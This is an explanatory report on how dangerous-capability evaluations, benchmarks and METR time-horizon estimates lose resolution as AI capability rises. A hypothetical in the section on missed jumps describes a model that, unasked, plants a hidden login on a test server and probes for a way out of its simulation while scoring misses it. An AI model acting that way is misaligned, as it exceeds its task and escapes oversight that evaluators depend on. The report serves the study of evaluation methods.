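# Capability evaluations sized to past AI models, and what they miss when capability jumps

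## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and how its size is chosen

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack, helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. Companies that build large language models run these tests on their own models, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and non-profits such as METR. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers have published safety frameworks naming capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers test whether a model has any of those capabilities and then decide on safeguards or further development.

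Some evaluations are like exams, with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. Others give the model a computer and a task. A model that uses tools in a loop and chooses each next step itself is called an agent. Agents make the size of a test important, because an agent can keep working for a long time and the evaluator has to stop it at some point.

### One task from start to finish

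Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could break into a small company's network without an expert's help. The evaluator builds a sealed simulation with two machines and gives the model a command line on one of them. The other runs a small file-sharing program with a deliberate flaw. The program doesn't check the length of a file name before copying it into memory. The second machine also holds a text file containing a random 32-character string, called the "flag", and the evaluator instructs the model to retrieve it. The model has to find the program on the network, download a copy, reverse-engineer it to find the flaw, write code that exploits the flaw, and open the text file.

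A single task is little evidence of what a model can do, so this one is part of a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that the evaluator uses to score every model. The suite might have sixty tasks, ranging from five-minute exercises to ten-hour jobs. Evaluators also build cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must complete a multi-step attack.

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when run by a scaffold, which Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls "the software that operates the agent". The scaffold passes the instructions to the model, and the model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command on the simulated machine, adds the output to the record and passes the whole record back. This repeats until the model submits an answer, gives up or reaches a limit.

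The usual limit is a token budget, which is the most text, counted in tokens (pieces of words), that the model may read and write on one attempt before the scaffold stops it. In the example it is 2 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts the model's input as well as its output, so when an agent receives the whole record at every step, the early parts count each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, then *n* steps use about 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) tokens. Two million tokens therefore allow 44 steps, and ten million allow only 99. To make the budget last longer, McFadyen and colleagues use compaction, in which the model replaces older parts of the record with a summary. Other evaluators cap the number of steps, the hours or the money instead.

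Before the scored runs, evaluators use prompts, tools, retries, computation or further training to get the model to show its full ability. This is called elicitation. On a few practice tasks, the evaluator may find that the model refuses to write attack code, or formats its commands so that the scaffold cannot run them. Neither failure has much to do with ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a system as having a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and elicitation is meant to make it try. Some developers keep a version of the model with reduced safety restrictions for this purpose. The practice tasks have to be different from the scored ones, or the evaluator ends up tuning the set-up to the answers. *Best Practice* (2026), from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,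 calls failure to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Even careful elicitation may leave some ability hidden. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do when better elicited.

The evaluator runs the file-server task five times, because a model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. McFadyen and colleagues also use five runs per task. Two runs return the right string. One submits a wrong string, and the scaffold stops the other two at 2 million tokens, one of them with a half-written exploit. A short script compares each answer with the flag and scores the model 2 out of 5, or 40%. With so few runs, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, which is one reason evaluators average over a whole suite of tasks. They also check the records for cheating. If the evaluator had left a copy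 of the flag in a log file, a model could have scored full marks without exploiting anything.

A score of 40% means little without a human baseline, the measured time or score of human experts on the same task. The evaluator hires four security professionals and gives them the same instructions and tools. Three succeed, in 4, 6 and 9 hours, and one gives up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which here is 6 hours. METR researcher David Rein explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that completion times vary by ratios, so one slow person would pull an ordinary average too far. METR leaves out failed attempts because people fail for reasons such as boredom or never having used a particular tool. METR thinks its baseline times are probably too high, because a contractor who has never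 seen the system needs longer than someone who works on it daily.

With human times for all sixty tasks, evaluators can also calculate a model's time horizon. This is how long humans take to complete tasks at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The doubling time is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double.

Evaluators use the results to conclude that the model has a dangerous capability (ruling it in) or lacks it (ruling it out). The two conclusions need different evidence, because a single genuine success shows that the model can do the file-server task, while a failure shows only that it did not do so with this scaffold, these prompts and this budget. To rule the capability out, the evaluator must argue that no realistic attacker would get much more from the model than the evaluator did. For biological and chemical weapons, the Frontier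 Model Forum describes one common argument that if a novice using the model performs well below expert level on the key tasks, an obstacle to serious harm remains.

Safety frameworks often test in stages. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for in-depth testing whenever preliminary tests "cannot rule out" a hazardous capability. The file-server result would trigger in-depth testing, since two of the three failed attempts ended at the budget limit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". A test that does find a capability shows only that harm is possible. *FUSE* (2026) notes that whether harm follows also depends on the setting, the user's intent and any filtering of the model's output.

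### Four choices, and why they follow past models

Four choices limit how much ability the invented test can measure: its longest task takes an expert ten hours, each attempt may use up to 2 million tokens, the scoring scale ends at "string correct", and one agent works alone with five attempts at each task. In principle, an evaluator could set each of these limits far beyond the abilities of any existing model, but few do, for good reasons.

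Evaluators choose the length of tasks according to how much information the results will give. A task that every model passes or every model fails cannot distinguish between models. Item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and test-taker ability on one scale, quantifies this. In its simplest form, a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)), and one attempt gives *p*(1 − *p*) of information about *θ*. This is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and falls towards zero as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. At a success rate of 99% it is about 0.01, so the evaluator needs about twenty-five such tasks to learn as much as from one well-matched task. With money for sixty tasks, it makes sense to choose mostly tasks that current models sometimes solve, plus a few harder ones. The suite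 then suits today's models, but as models improve it drifts towards saturation, where the best models score near the maximum and the suite can no longer distinguish between them.

Long tasks are also expensive to make and to time. Rein estimated that the human baselines for METR's main set of tasks cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, possibly the low hundreds of thousands, and thought that creating the tasks cost even more. Costs rise faster than task length because long tasks require rarer specialists, who charge more and fail more often. If an evaluator wants three successful times on a forty-hour task and half the experts fail, timing that one task can take 240 hours of specialist work. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports timing experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relying on experts' estimates for the rest.

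Evaluators tend to lengthen a suite once models have caught up with it. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that most tasks in its suite took people eight hours or less, that frontier models could already complete many of them, and that it was "therefore" building longer ones. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

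Token budgets have also been set from the behaviour of past models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that caps keep tests affordable and comparable, and that they assume a larger budget would not change the result much. This was roughly true of older models. They lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches, so extra tokens mostly added cost. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which draws on a joint testing exercise, justifies a cap this way. The testers took finished runs and checked which ones would still have succeeded with a smaller budget. From the behaviour of two models, they concluded that 5 million tokens offered "almost no additional benefit". That was a reasonable finding about those two models, but it may not hold for the next one. A cap is also hard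 to change once it is in place, because scores under a new cap are not comparable with the old ones. AISI keeps its narrow cyber suite at 2.5 million tokens for this reason, while acknowledging that the cap understates what frontier models can do.

A model usually gets the top score by completing the task, such as by passing all the tests or finding the correct flag, or by matching a human expert's score. While models were well below that level, evaluators needed to distinguish between weaker performances, for example by giving points for each stage of an attack, and didn't need to measure anything higher. Automatic scoring also favours results that a program can check. A program can easily check a 32-character flag, but it is much harder to score whether the break-in was quick, quiet or likely to work on a different network.

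Cost and habit mostly determine the number of agents and attempts. The International Network advises evaluators to weigh repeated trials against their budget, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that some common assessments test models one at a time and may miss what several could do together. Testing one agent alone was probably the natural choice when a single agent struggled to finish a task. The number of attempts matters even for a model that never changes. If each attempt at the file-server task succeeds with probability 0.4, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. An average score measures how reliable the model is, but an attacker who can easily try again may care more about the chance of succeeding at least once.

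### Three ways to miss a jump

When a new model is much more capable than the models evaluators used to choose these limits, the score may rise by far less than the ability did. This could happen for three reasons.

A suite may not have tasks hard enough to show a new model's limit. Suppose the previous best model solved 55 of the sixty tasks and the new one solves 59. The score rises from 92% to 98% whether the hardest tasks the new model can do would take an expert two days or two months. Finding the limit requires longer or harder tasks. Giving the model more tokens would not help, and might push the score even closer to 100%.

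A test may stop the model early, as it did in two of the five runs above. The remedy is to raise the cap on computation and plot a capability curve, which shows the model's score against the computation it was allowed to use. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains. Adding harder tasks without raising the cap would make the problem worse, because longer tasks tend to need more tokens and the cap cuts them off first.

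The scoring may also leave out the new behaviour. Suppose the stronger model reads the flag and then, unasked, installs a hidden login on the file server and starts probing for a way out of the simulation. The scoring code only compares 32 characters, so it records the same pass it would give a weaker model that stopped at the flag. Harder tasks or a larger budget would not change that result. Somebody has to read the records, notice what the model did and build a test that counts it.

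An evaluator can often tell these faults apart by looking at how the runs ended. If the model fails hardly any of the hardest tasks, the suite is probably too easy. If many runs fail at the token limit, the budget is probably too small. The scoring fault may not show up in the scores.

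## What a score near the maximum can and cannot tell

Sarvam-105B, a language model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scores 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions from many disciplines, it scores 11.2% with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7%. Agarwal and Jain (2026) collected these figures in August 2026 for *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* and found that the leading developers they reviewed no longer publish MATH-500 results. A model can get nearly full marks on MATH-500 and still trail the best by more than fifty points on a harder test, so a near-maximum MATH-500 score is now weak evidence of how strong a model is.

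### What counts as saturated

A benchmark is a standard test that developers use to compare models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the benchmark's empirical ceiling, which in practice means the highest score any model has reached. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, five models might all score about 40% because they lack the same skill, or because the test is too noisy to separate them. A new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

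Reaching human level is different from scoring near the maximum. Models can all outscore people on a benchmark and still get measurably different scores, and many benchmarks have no trustworthy human score for comparison.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark, *s*₁ down to *s*₅, and compare the gap between first and fifth with the noise. Normally the standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). They replace *n* with √*n*, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results, and combine the noise in the two scores:

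SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. On MATH-500, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. With 500 questions, SE is 3.4 percentage points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

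Of the 60 text-based benchmarks examined in the paper, 29 had an index it classes as high (at least 0.7), and 14 of those reached 0.9. The count of 29 is sensitive to the choice of √*n*. With the ordinary *n*, the SE for MATH-500 shrinks to 0.7 points and its index drops from 0.92 to 0.14. Across all 60 benchmarks, that change barely affects the ranking (the correlation is 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same band (the paper uses five).

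The formula also leaves out the second condition, because it doesn't measure how close the scores are to a ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 even though its best models score about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. It is safer to read "29 of 60" as the number of benchmarks on which the top models have similar scores, for whatever reason.

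Age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of a high index. The effect of age is modest in the raw counts, with 43% of benchmarks from the past two years saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, because a larger *n* lowers the noise and so lowers the index for the same gap. Neither keeping the questions private nor asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made a measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their questions private. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were also older.

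The index is less useful to a safety evaluator, who usually wants to know about one new model. A large enough jump in capability can take that model close to a test's maximum score before the top scores have bunched together. In Agarwal and Jain's survey, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, was 30.2%, from Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's announcement of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, gives a score of 99.9%. If the other top models were still at 30% or below, the index for ARC-AGI-3 would be almost exactly zero, meaning no saturation, even though the test had almost no room left to measure improvement on Astra.

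### What passing every task proves

Suppose a model attempts the six hardest tasks in a suite once each and passes them all. If its true success rate on tasks like these is *p*, and the tasks are independent, the chance of six passes is *p*⁶. That chance is 5% when *p* = 0.05^(1/6), or about 0.61, so the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 61%. A model that fails nearly four such tasks in ten could have passed all six by luck. Showing a rate above 90% at the same confidence takes 29 passes without a failure, and showing 95% takes 59, which is about the size of the whole invented suite in the previous section.

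Assuming that the six tasks are independent probably overstates what six passes show. If all six depend on the same trick, six passes may be little more evidence than one, and a single pass shows at 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 5%. Repeating each task helps to separate luck from reliability on that task, but it doesn't make the set of tasks more varied.

The calculation gives no upper limit on ability and does not show how the model would perform on harder tasks. In the item response theory formula from the previous section, where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* the task's difficulty, a pass rate of 61% corresponds to *θ* = *b* + 0.43, so six passes on tasks of equal difficulty put the model's ability at least slightly above that difficulty. But the probability of six passes keeps rising towards 1 as *θ* increases, so the ability that best fits the data is infinite.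 An evaluator who wants a finite estimate has to add an assumption, such as how far new models usually improve on old ones.

Easy tasks reveal little about a model even before it passes all of them. Suppose its ability rises by one unit on the *θ* scale. On sixty tasks that it previously passed half the time, its success rate rises to 73%, and its expected passes rise from 30 to 44. On sixty tasks that it previously passed 99% of the time, its expected passes rise only from 59.4 to 59.8, which is too small a change to notice.

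Random variation in the score also shrinks near 100%, but more slowly than the effect of ability on the score. The pass rate changes with ability at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of one attempt is also *p*(1 − *p*). Information is the square of that rate divided by the variance, which gives the *p*(1 − *p*) of the previous section. With sixty tasks, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.26 units at a 50% pass rate and 1.3 units at 99%.

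A score near the maximum can show that a model has the capability being tested, but it can't rule out more dangerous ones. Once a model passes every task in a safety test, the developer needs other evidence to argue that the model is not dangerous.

### Two tests and their histories

AI models went from solving almost none of the problems in FrontierMath to solving almost all of them in less than two years. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The first three tiers came out in November 2024, when leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The Fields medallist Terence Tao thought the hardest of them might remain beyond AI for several years. By April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20%, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, and Epoch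 began a fourth tier of research-level problems.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of about fifty problems, opened on 11 July 2025 with a best score of about 5%, according to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gave 6.3% for o4-mini, a difference of less than one problem. Epoch AI suggested at the time that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). On a corrected version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

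The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems would give a score of 97.6%. By the same kind of reasoning as for the six tasks, Astra's true success rate on problems like these could be as low as about 89%. The score doesn't show how much harder the problems would have to be for Astra to fail half of them.

A much harder test was already available. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours to produce a proof or disproof that passes a computer check. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 solved none, so this test couldn't separate two models that were seven points apart on Tier 4.

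Astra's limit could lie anywhere in the wide gap between the two results, which don't measure quite the same thing. The Erdős test also requires a proof written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and writing one can be a large project in itself. Epoch's less systematic attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, raised Astra's total to five problems. The score of 3% was a poor guide to how long the problems would remain unsolved. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single OpenAI release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

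Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), reported a best score of 8% in early 2025. Claude Opus 5 had reached 64.7% with tools by August 2026, and in November *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 74.2% with tools for Fable 5.2. Some of the rise may come from the tools rather than the models. With 2,500 questions, a score of 74% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the exam can still detect a difference of a few points between strong models. On Tier 4, each problem is worth 2.4 points, and Astra has at most one problem left to solve.

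### Faulty tasks and the real ceiling

These calculations assume that a perfect model would score 100%, but mistakes in the answer key lower that ceiling. After OpenAI found more errors than expected in FrontierMath, Epoch AI used two AI models to pick out suspect problems and had mathematicians check them. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve of the original fifty problems and removed seven.

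If correct answers to all nineteen of those problems had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about three-fifths of the available marks. That is the worst case, since some of the errors may not have affected the scoring. Still, the rise from 38% to 83% reflects changes in both the models and the test.

When scores level off below 100%, an evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether the models can't do better or errors in the answer key are holding the scores down. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, had checks that rejected working solutions. They also found documented quality problems, including wrong answers and leaked questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

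Tasks with wrong answer keys tend to look like the hardest in a suite, because almost every model fails them. If two of the six tasks that look hardest have wrong keys, even a perfect model passes only four of them, and the evaluator may report room for improvement that doesn't exist.

Faulty tasks can also inflate scores. When Tier 4 opened, models had solved three of its problems, but their solutions relied on assumptions they hadn't properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, told Epoch's followers that earlier AI systems looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. Grading only the final answer gives both approaches the same mark.

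FrontierMath scores could also be suspect because OpenAI funded the test and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions. There is little sign that this access helped its models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch held back, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If Astra got 40 of the 41 private problems right, it missed at most one of those Epoch held back.

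### Whether harder tasks cost more and more

The obvious remedy for a test with scores near the maximum is to write harder tasks, but *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that this becomes ever more expensive. In the paper's model, a score is the AI system's true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise divided by *B*, the benchmark's validity, which is the sum of the usefulness of its tasks. A task is most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the best current models, and less useful if it has leaked into training data. This is close to item response theory, except that Esposito and Zhang assume that usefulness peaks where difficulty matches ability, rather than deriving it.

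As models improve, old tasks lose their usefulness, *B* falls and scores become noisier. The replacements must match the ability of the new best models, *c*. If a task of difficulty *d* costs *C*(*d*) to write, each replacement costs about *C*(*c*). Esposito and Zhang assume that *C* rises at an increasing rate, because very few experts can write the hardest tasks. They add that a private test-maker pays the whole cost but captures only part of the public benefit, and so invests too little.

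The accelerating cost is therefore an assumption of the model and needs support from data. Esposito and Zhang use pay records for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who do AI training and evaluation work. On average, this work pays them 15% to 25% more per hour than their main jobs. The premium is about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after controlling for field, credentials and experience.

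This shows that harder work paid better at one point in time. It doesn't show that the price rose as models improved, let alone at an increasing rate. Most of the work probably had nothing to do with writing benchmark questions. The 28-point gap is also fairly small. Considering hourly pay alone, a test-maker could offset it by writing somewhat fewer tasks.

The records come from micro1, a company that recruits experts for this kind of work and stands to gain if its customers believe that expert judgement is scarce. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists Esposito as micro1's chief economist and Ansari as its founder and chief executive. The figures could still be right, but they are hard to check because Esposito and Zhang cite a manuscript in preparation as the reference for the dataset.

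People who run tests provide better evidence of rising costs. Most of the people who wrote Tier 4 problems were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who did weeks of research to produce a single problem. For a related set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page lists payments to mathematicians as the main cost. Grading can also take a lot of expert time. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought thirty experts together for two days in October to grade five systems' answers to ten problems, which took more than a day of expert time per answer. Between them, the systems solved all ten problems.

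FrontierMath Erdős is a partial counterexample. Its problems are far harder than those in Tier 4, but Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose all 68 from an existing list, so nobody had to invent them. Fifty already had computer-readable statements, AI wrote the statements for the other eighteen, and a program checks the proofs. Most of the money went to running the test rather than writing it. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and Epoch's attempts as a whole cost over $220,000.

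Mathematics is unusual, though, because it has many unsolved problems and a program that can check an answer nobody yet knows. An evaluator testing whether a model can plan a biological experiment has neither, and probably needs more expert time for each harder task. It is still unknown whether the expert time needed grows at an accelerating rate, as Esposito and Zhang assume.

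## Why time-horizon estimates fail near the longest task

METR assumes that a model's chance of success follows a particular curve as tasks take people longer, so it can express the model's ability in hours even when the model fails few tasks. But as that ability approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate depends more on the assumed curve and less on the results.

### From task results to a number of hours

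METR first times people on the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length, *t*, is based on how long the successful attempts took, except for 21 tasks whose length researchers had to estimate.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and METR marks every run as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a graded score, so METR sets a pass mark for them. For example, on a set of machine-learning tasks rated at eight hours, an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

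METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

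This is almost the item response theory formula from earlier sections, with log₂ *h* as the model's ability and log₂ *t* as the task's difficulty. Item response theory normally works out a task's difficulty from who passes it, while METR bases it on how long humans take. That gives the scale a unit people understand and puts very different models on one chart. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. AISI also calculates time horizons for cyber tasks, using its own suite.

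With *β* = 0.6, a model succeeds on 50% of tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon, *h*, 65% of tasks half that long and 77% of tasks a quarter that long. Its 80% horizon is *h* × 2^(−ln 4/*β*), or about a fifth of *h*. This matches reasonably well with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Thomas Kwa, in a note published by METR (2026), describes the time horizon as the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

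### How little six long tasks reveal

Suppose the six longest tasks in a suite each take people 16 hours, and *β* is 0.6. The table gives the expected number of passes for models with different horizons. The last column shows the same models on six 64-hour tasks.

| Model's true horizon | Chance of passing a 16-hour task | Expected passes on six 16-hour tasks | Expected passes on six 64-hour tasks |
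|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 32 hours | 65% | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 64 hours | 77% | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 128 hours | 86% | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 256 hours | 92% | 5.5 | 4.6 |

A model with a 32-hour horizon should pass 3.9 of the six 16-hour tasks on average, and one with a 128-hour horizon should pass 5.1. A fourfold difference in horizon therefore produces about one extra pass, a difference that luck can easily hide. If each model tries each task once, the 32-hour model has a 31% chance of passing at least five, and the 128-hour model has a 20% chance of passing four or fewer.

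Eight runs at one long task may reveal little more than one run does, because a model's repeated runs on a task often all have the same result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

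Longer tasks help, and so does having more of them. On six 64-hour tasks, the gap between the 32-hour and 128-hour models grows from a little over one pass to a little under two. Even if all six tasks matched a model's horizon and the evaluator knew *β*, a 95% confidence interval based on those tasks alone would run from about a sixth of the true horizon to six times it. With sixty such tasks, the interval would run from a little over half the true horizon to 1.8 times it, so an evaluator whose models have outgrown the suite needs dozens of new long tasks.

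### The first suite and its enlargement

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, of which 66 were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 were software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour machine-learning problems. Only 14 of the 170 took eight hours or more. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster on a graphics chip.

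This suite had so few long tasks that the error bars for strong models were wide. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In his note for METR, Kwa insists that the error bars are meant seriously.

METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping. It randomly draws task families from the suite, then tasks within them, then runs of those tasks, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. By chance, some draws leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed. In those draws the curve barely falls within the range of the data, and the fitted horizon can be enormous. Few draws push the estimate down as far, because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks the model can clearly do, so the intervals stretch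 much further upwards than downwards.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's estimate changed only slightly, to 5 hours 20 minutes, but its interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. The upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

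Part of that gain in precision is less reliable than it appears. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, compared with six measured out of 14 in the first suite. The bootstrap treats every task length as exact, so errors in the estimates do not widen the interval.

The new tasks also changed the apparent speed of progress. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time shortened from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, although METR re-estimated fewer of them for version 1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Doubling time depends partly on the task suite, so an evaluator who changes suites may mistake the effect of that change for faster progress.

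### Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and the 16-hour notice

The enlarged suite was adequate for only a few weeks. On 20 February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with an estimated horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours.

Alexander Barry explains the mistake in a note for METR. The procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model's curve is still above 50% at the task lengths where METR has most of its data, so the shallower curve reached 50% at too long a task length, and the estimated horizon was too long. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

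*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, which is less than half the upper end. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally and also gave a simpler count. Of the suite's 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once, including four that it solved reliably, which left only five that it never solved.

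We can't tell from these results whether Opus 4.6 was a jump. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon should have reached about seven and a half hours by then. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above that, at twelve hours, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours easily includes both the trend value and a horizon five times longer than the estimate.

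Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are highly correlated, because if a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long. We can therefore be more confident that Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 than about the size of the difference.

On 8 May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, one fewer than in the worked example. METR called measurements in this range "unstable" and stopped giving precise estimates for models above it. The same day, it put a notice on its chart page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The intervals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 overlap almost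 completely and are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a very large one. METR's next suite, which Kinniment and colleagues presented in November, added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why the highest estimates may be too high

A suite with too few long tasks can exaggerate a gain in ability as well as hide one. When a model solves most of the long tasks, its results on shorter tasks help determine where the curve crosses 50%, and their effect can be perverse.

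Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points falls to 50% at about 30 hours. Now suppose the model passes 95% of the one-hour tasks and does no better on the eight-hour ones. The curve is steeper and reaches 50% at about 19 hours, so the model's estimated horizon has fallen by more than a third even though the model has improved.

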